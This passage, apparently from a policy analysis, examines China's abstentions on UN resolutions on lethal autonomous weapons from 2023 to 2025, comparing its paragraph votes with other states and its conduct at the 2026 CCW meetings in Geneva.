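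India's record does not fit the forum explanation perfectly either. It voted against the 2023 text, which only commissioned a report, but only abstained on the 2024 text, which went further outside the CCW. Its objections also went beyond the forum. In 2024 it complained that the draft used contentious concepts and brought in human rights law, which it thought did not belong in the First Committee. But its move from abstention to support in 2025 is what one would expect if it cared a good deal about the forum.

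Eight of the fifteen states that abstained in the 2024 plenary vote neither abstained nor voted against the resolution in 2025: Estonia, Fiji, India, Latvia, Lithuania, Romania, Syria and Ukraine. Some may have been absent, so not all eight necessarily voted in favour. Still, the change suggests that the new text removed an obstacle for several governments, and that China had some other objection.

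The 2023 vote supports the same conclusion. Australia, Japan, Poland, South Korea and the United States told the committee that they preferred the CCW or the GGE, but all five voted yes. Zhang was right that many countries shared China's view of the forum, but many of them did not think it a reason to abstain. Australia and the United States also said that it was not the right time to negotiate a binding instrument, so doubts about timing did not make abstention necessary either, at least on a text that only asked for a report.

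Two features of the 2025 resolution could still explain China's vote without any hidden motive:

- **Future negotiations.** The Assembly looked ahead to negotiations before states had agreed on definition and scope, so China may have thought it put the steps in the wrong order.
- **The wider term.** The sponsors continued to use "autonomous weapons systems" alongside the narrower phrase in the title. China had named this as one of its two concerns in 2023, and moving the work back to Geneva did nothing to resolve it.

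Lethality is the first of the five features in China's description of the weapons it would ban. Dropping the word "lethal" could expand the subject to include systems that disable equipment or jam communications without killing anyone, so an objection to the omission is partly about how much a treaty might cover.

An objection to the forum alone could explain China's 2025 vote only if China wanted the Assembly to leave the matter entirely to the CCW. A government with that view would still have had reason to object, because the Assembly kept the subject on its own agenda and noted the New York consultations with appreciation. This explanation is possible, but it seems less likely than a continuing objection to the wording or to the mention of negotiations.

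### The votes on single paragraphs

Before the committee votes on a whole draft, a delegation can ask for separate votes on particular paragraphs. These votes can show which passages a state dislikes, but they are less informative for China because it abstained on almost all of them.

| Year | Paragraphs put to a separate vote | China's votes in the First Committee |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 11 | Yes on one, abstained on ten |
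| 2024 | 19 | Abstained on all 19 |
| 2025 | 11 | Unconfirmed |

In 2023, China supported only one paragraph, which notes the serious challenges that AI and autonomy in weapons raise. That paragraph refers to "autonomy in weapons systems" rather than to a class of autonomous weapons, so it avoids the confusion that China complained about. China abstained on the statement that international law applies to autonomous weapons systems, on the concern about an arms race, and on all four operative paragraphs, including the request for a report.

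In 2024 China abstained on both central and routine passages. According to the United Nations record, it abstained on the paragraph noting the Secretary-General's calls for a treaty, all five paragraphs about the New York consultations, and the decision to discuss the subject again the following year. It again abstained on the paragraph about international law.

China's two stated concerns can account for most of this. Seven of the nineteen paragraphs use the wider term without "lethal". Another six set up the consultations or keep the subject on the Assembly's agenda. Five more refer to the Assembly's earlier resolution, the report it had commissioned, or work outside the CCW, such as in the Human Rights Council. A government that objected to the forum might reasonably decline to endorse those as well.

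China voted for the remaining paragraph, on the challenges of AI and autonomy, in 2023 but abstained on it in 2024, although the sponsors had kept it. Neither concern explains the change. China's position may have hardened, or the delegation may have decided to abstain on every paragraph of a text it did not support. The second explanation seems at least as likely, and if it is right, the paragraph votes are weak evidence of China's view of each passage.

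Such a pattern can be misleading. Fiji also abstained on all nineteen paragraphs in 2024, but then voted for the draft as a whole.

The paragraphs most useful for testing China's motives did not get separate votes. In 2024 these included the passages encouraging states to join the GGE's work and calling on the group to finish its mandate, preferably by the end of 2025. A yes vote on the first of these would have supported China's claim that it objected to the forum and not to progress. There was also no separate vote on the importance of the human role in the use of force, or on the rule against using weapons that cannot comply with international humanitarian law. Votes on those passages might have revealed something about China's military intentions. Russia and Israel requested that year's separate votes, according to Reaching Critical Will, so the choice of paragraphs reflects their objections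 more than China's.

For 2025, Reaching Critical Will gives the totals for each paragraph but does not name the states. The paragraph that mentions future negotiations drew the most dissent in the committee, with 135 votes for, 5 against and 13 abstentions. Only 13 states opposed or abstained on the draft as a whole, so at least five of the 18 that did so on this paragraph either voted for the full text or missed that vote. If China voted for every paragraph except this one, that would be good evidence for an objection to timing. If it abstained on all eleven, the record would be as uninformative as in 2024.

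### What other states meant by the same votes

Comparing the committee votes in 2024 shows how different the reasons for an abstention can be.

| State | International law applies | Calls for a treaty noted | New York consultations (five paragraphs) | Draft as a whole |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| China | Abstained | Abstained | Abstained on all | Abstained |
| India | No | Yes | Yes on three, abstained on two | Abstained |
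| Poland | Yes | No | No on all | Abstained |
| Ukraine | Yes | Abstained | Abstained on all | Abstained |
| Russia | Abstained | No | No on all | No |
| United States | Yes | Abstained | Yes on all | Yes |

Ukraine supported thirteen of the nineteen paragraphs and abstained only on the treaty calls and the New York consultations. Its stated reasons for 2024 are unconfirmed, but its votes suggest that it objected only to those provisions. It had voted for the first resolution in 2023, and it stopped abstaining once the Assembly dropped the consultations.

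Poland objected more strongly, voting against the six paragraphs on which Ukraine abstained, but it too abstained on the whole draft. Its reasons in 2024 are also unconfirmed. In 2023 it had explained its yes vote by saying that that year's draft tied the subject to the GGE "in a satisfactory manner" and that other forums were less suitable because they often lacked technical capacity and did not balance humanitarian concerns against military necessity. The New York consultations would have troubled a government with that view.

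But Poland abstained again in 2025, after the consultations had been dropped. Its vote against even noting the calls for a treaty suggests that it also had doubts about a treaty itself, or at least about the one the Secretary-General wanted. Poland's record is a reason not to read too much into China's, because Poland, a US ally with a history of supporting the CCW, also abstained in both 2024 and 2025.

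Türkiye comes closer to China. It abstained on all three resolutions, and in 2023 and 2024 it abstained on every paragraph put to a separate vote in the committee. In 2023 it gave both of China's reasons, the risk of a parallel process and the inconsistent terminology. But it also considered existing international law sufficient, whereas China sees a gap in the law, so states that raise the same objections to a draft may still want different things from the talks.

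Russia had the same two objections as China. In the Russian Foreign Ministry's *Statement by the Representative of the Delegation of the Russian Federation* (2024), the delegate accused the sponsors of undermining the GGE by opening a parallel track in New York. He also complained that they used "lethal autonomous weapons systems" and "autonomous weapons systems" inconsistently, which could make it harder for the GGE to agree on a common characterisation.

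Yet Russia voted no, most likely because it rejects the goal as well as the method. Besides opposing any new binding instrument, it told the committee in 2024 that autonomous weapons could be more effective than human operators and make fewer errors. China says it supports an eventual ban on fully autonomous weapons, so an abstention fits its public position better than a no vote would. An abstention would also make sense if China privately agreed with Russia but wanted to avoid the political consequences of opposing the resolution.

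The US record shows that a vote can change for reasons that have little to do with the text. In 2023 the United States voted yes despite its preference for the CCW, because the Secretary-General's report could help the GGE. In 2024 it voted yes again and supported all five paragraphs on the New York consultations. It voted no in 2025, even though the Assembly had dropped the consultations, which should have made the text easier for it to accept. By then the administration had changed, and that autumn the United States also opposed two other resolutions on military AI. A broader change of policy explains the no vote better than anything in the LAWS resolution.

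China did not join that broader opposition when the Assembly voted in 2025 on a separate resolution about AI in the military domain, which includes uses other than weapons. The resolution passed the plenary by 167 votes to 5, with 5 abstentions. China did not abstain either, but whether it voted yes or did not vote is unconfirmed without the full roll call.

This makes it unlikely that China abstained on LAWS because it objects to any Assembly resolution on military AI. It fits the forum explanation, since the GGE covers only LAWS and a wider discussion would duplicate less of its work. It also fits the explanation based on military options, because a general resolution on AI is less likely than one on LAWS to lead to a ban on particular weapons.

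### What China did in Geneva in 2026

China's conduct in the CCW should be a better test of these explanations than its General Assembly votes, because it cannot object to the CCW as a forum. If its concern was the lack of an agreed definition, it should have become more willing to negotiate as states settled one. If it wanted to keep its options open, it would have had reason to narrow the definition, delay the drafting or prefer a non-binding instrument.

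China could have blocked both the GGE's September text defining LAWS and the review conference's November decision to have experts draft an instrument whose legal force was undecided. It did not block either, which counts against the idea that it wants to stop all progress in its preferred forum.

China's acceptance of the November decision is weaker evidence that it wants a binding treaty, because a government that wanted to avoid legal limits could accept it without giving up much. Press reports about resistance at the conference focus on Russia and the United States, and do not establish whether China pressed for a stronger result or was content with this one.

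China's statements at the two meetings are unconfirmed, as is whether it was among the 98 states that Stop Killer Robots counted in favour of a binding instrument. The November conference was China's first major opportunity to act on its promise to support negotiations once states had agreed on definition and scope. Support for a binding protocol there would be strong evidence that its earlier objection was mainly about timing. A request for further work on definitions would be harder to interpret, because the September text may have left real disagreements about scope unresolved. If China accepted the definition but still resisted a binding instrument, the explanation based on military options would be more convincing.
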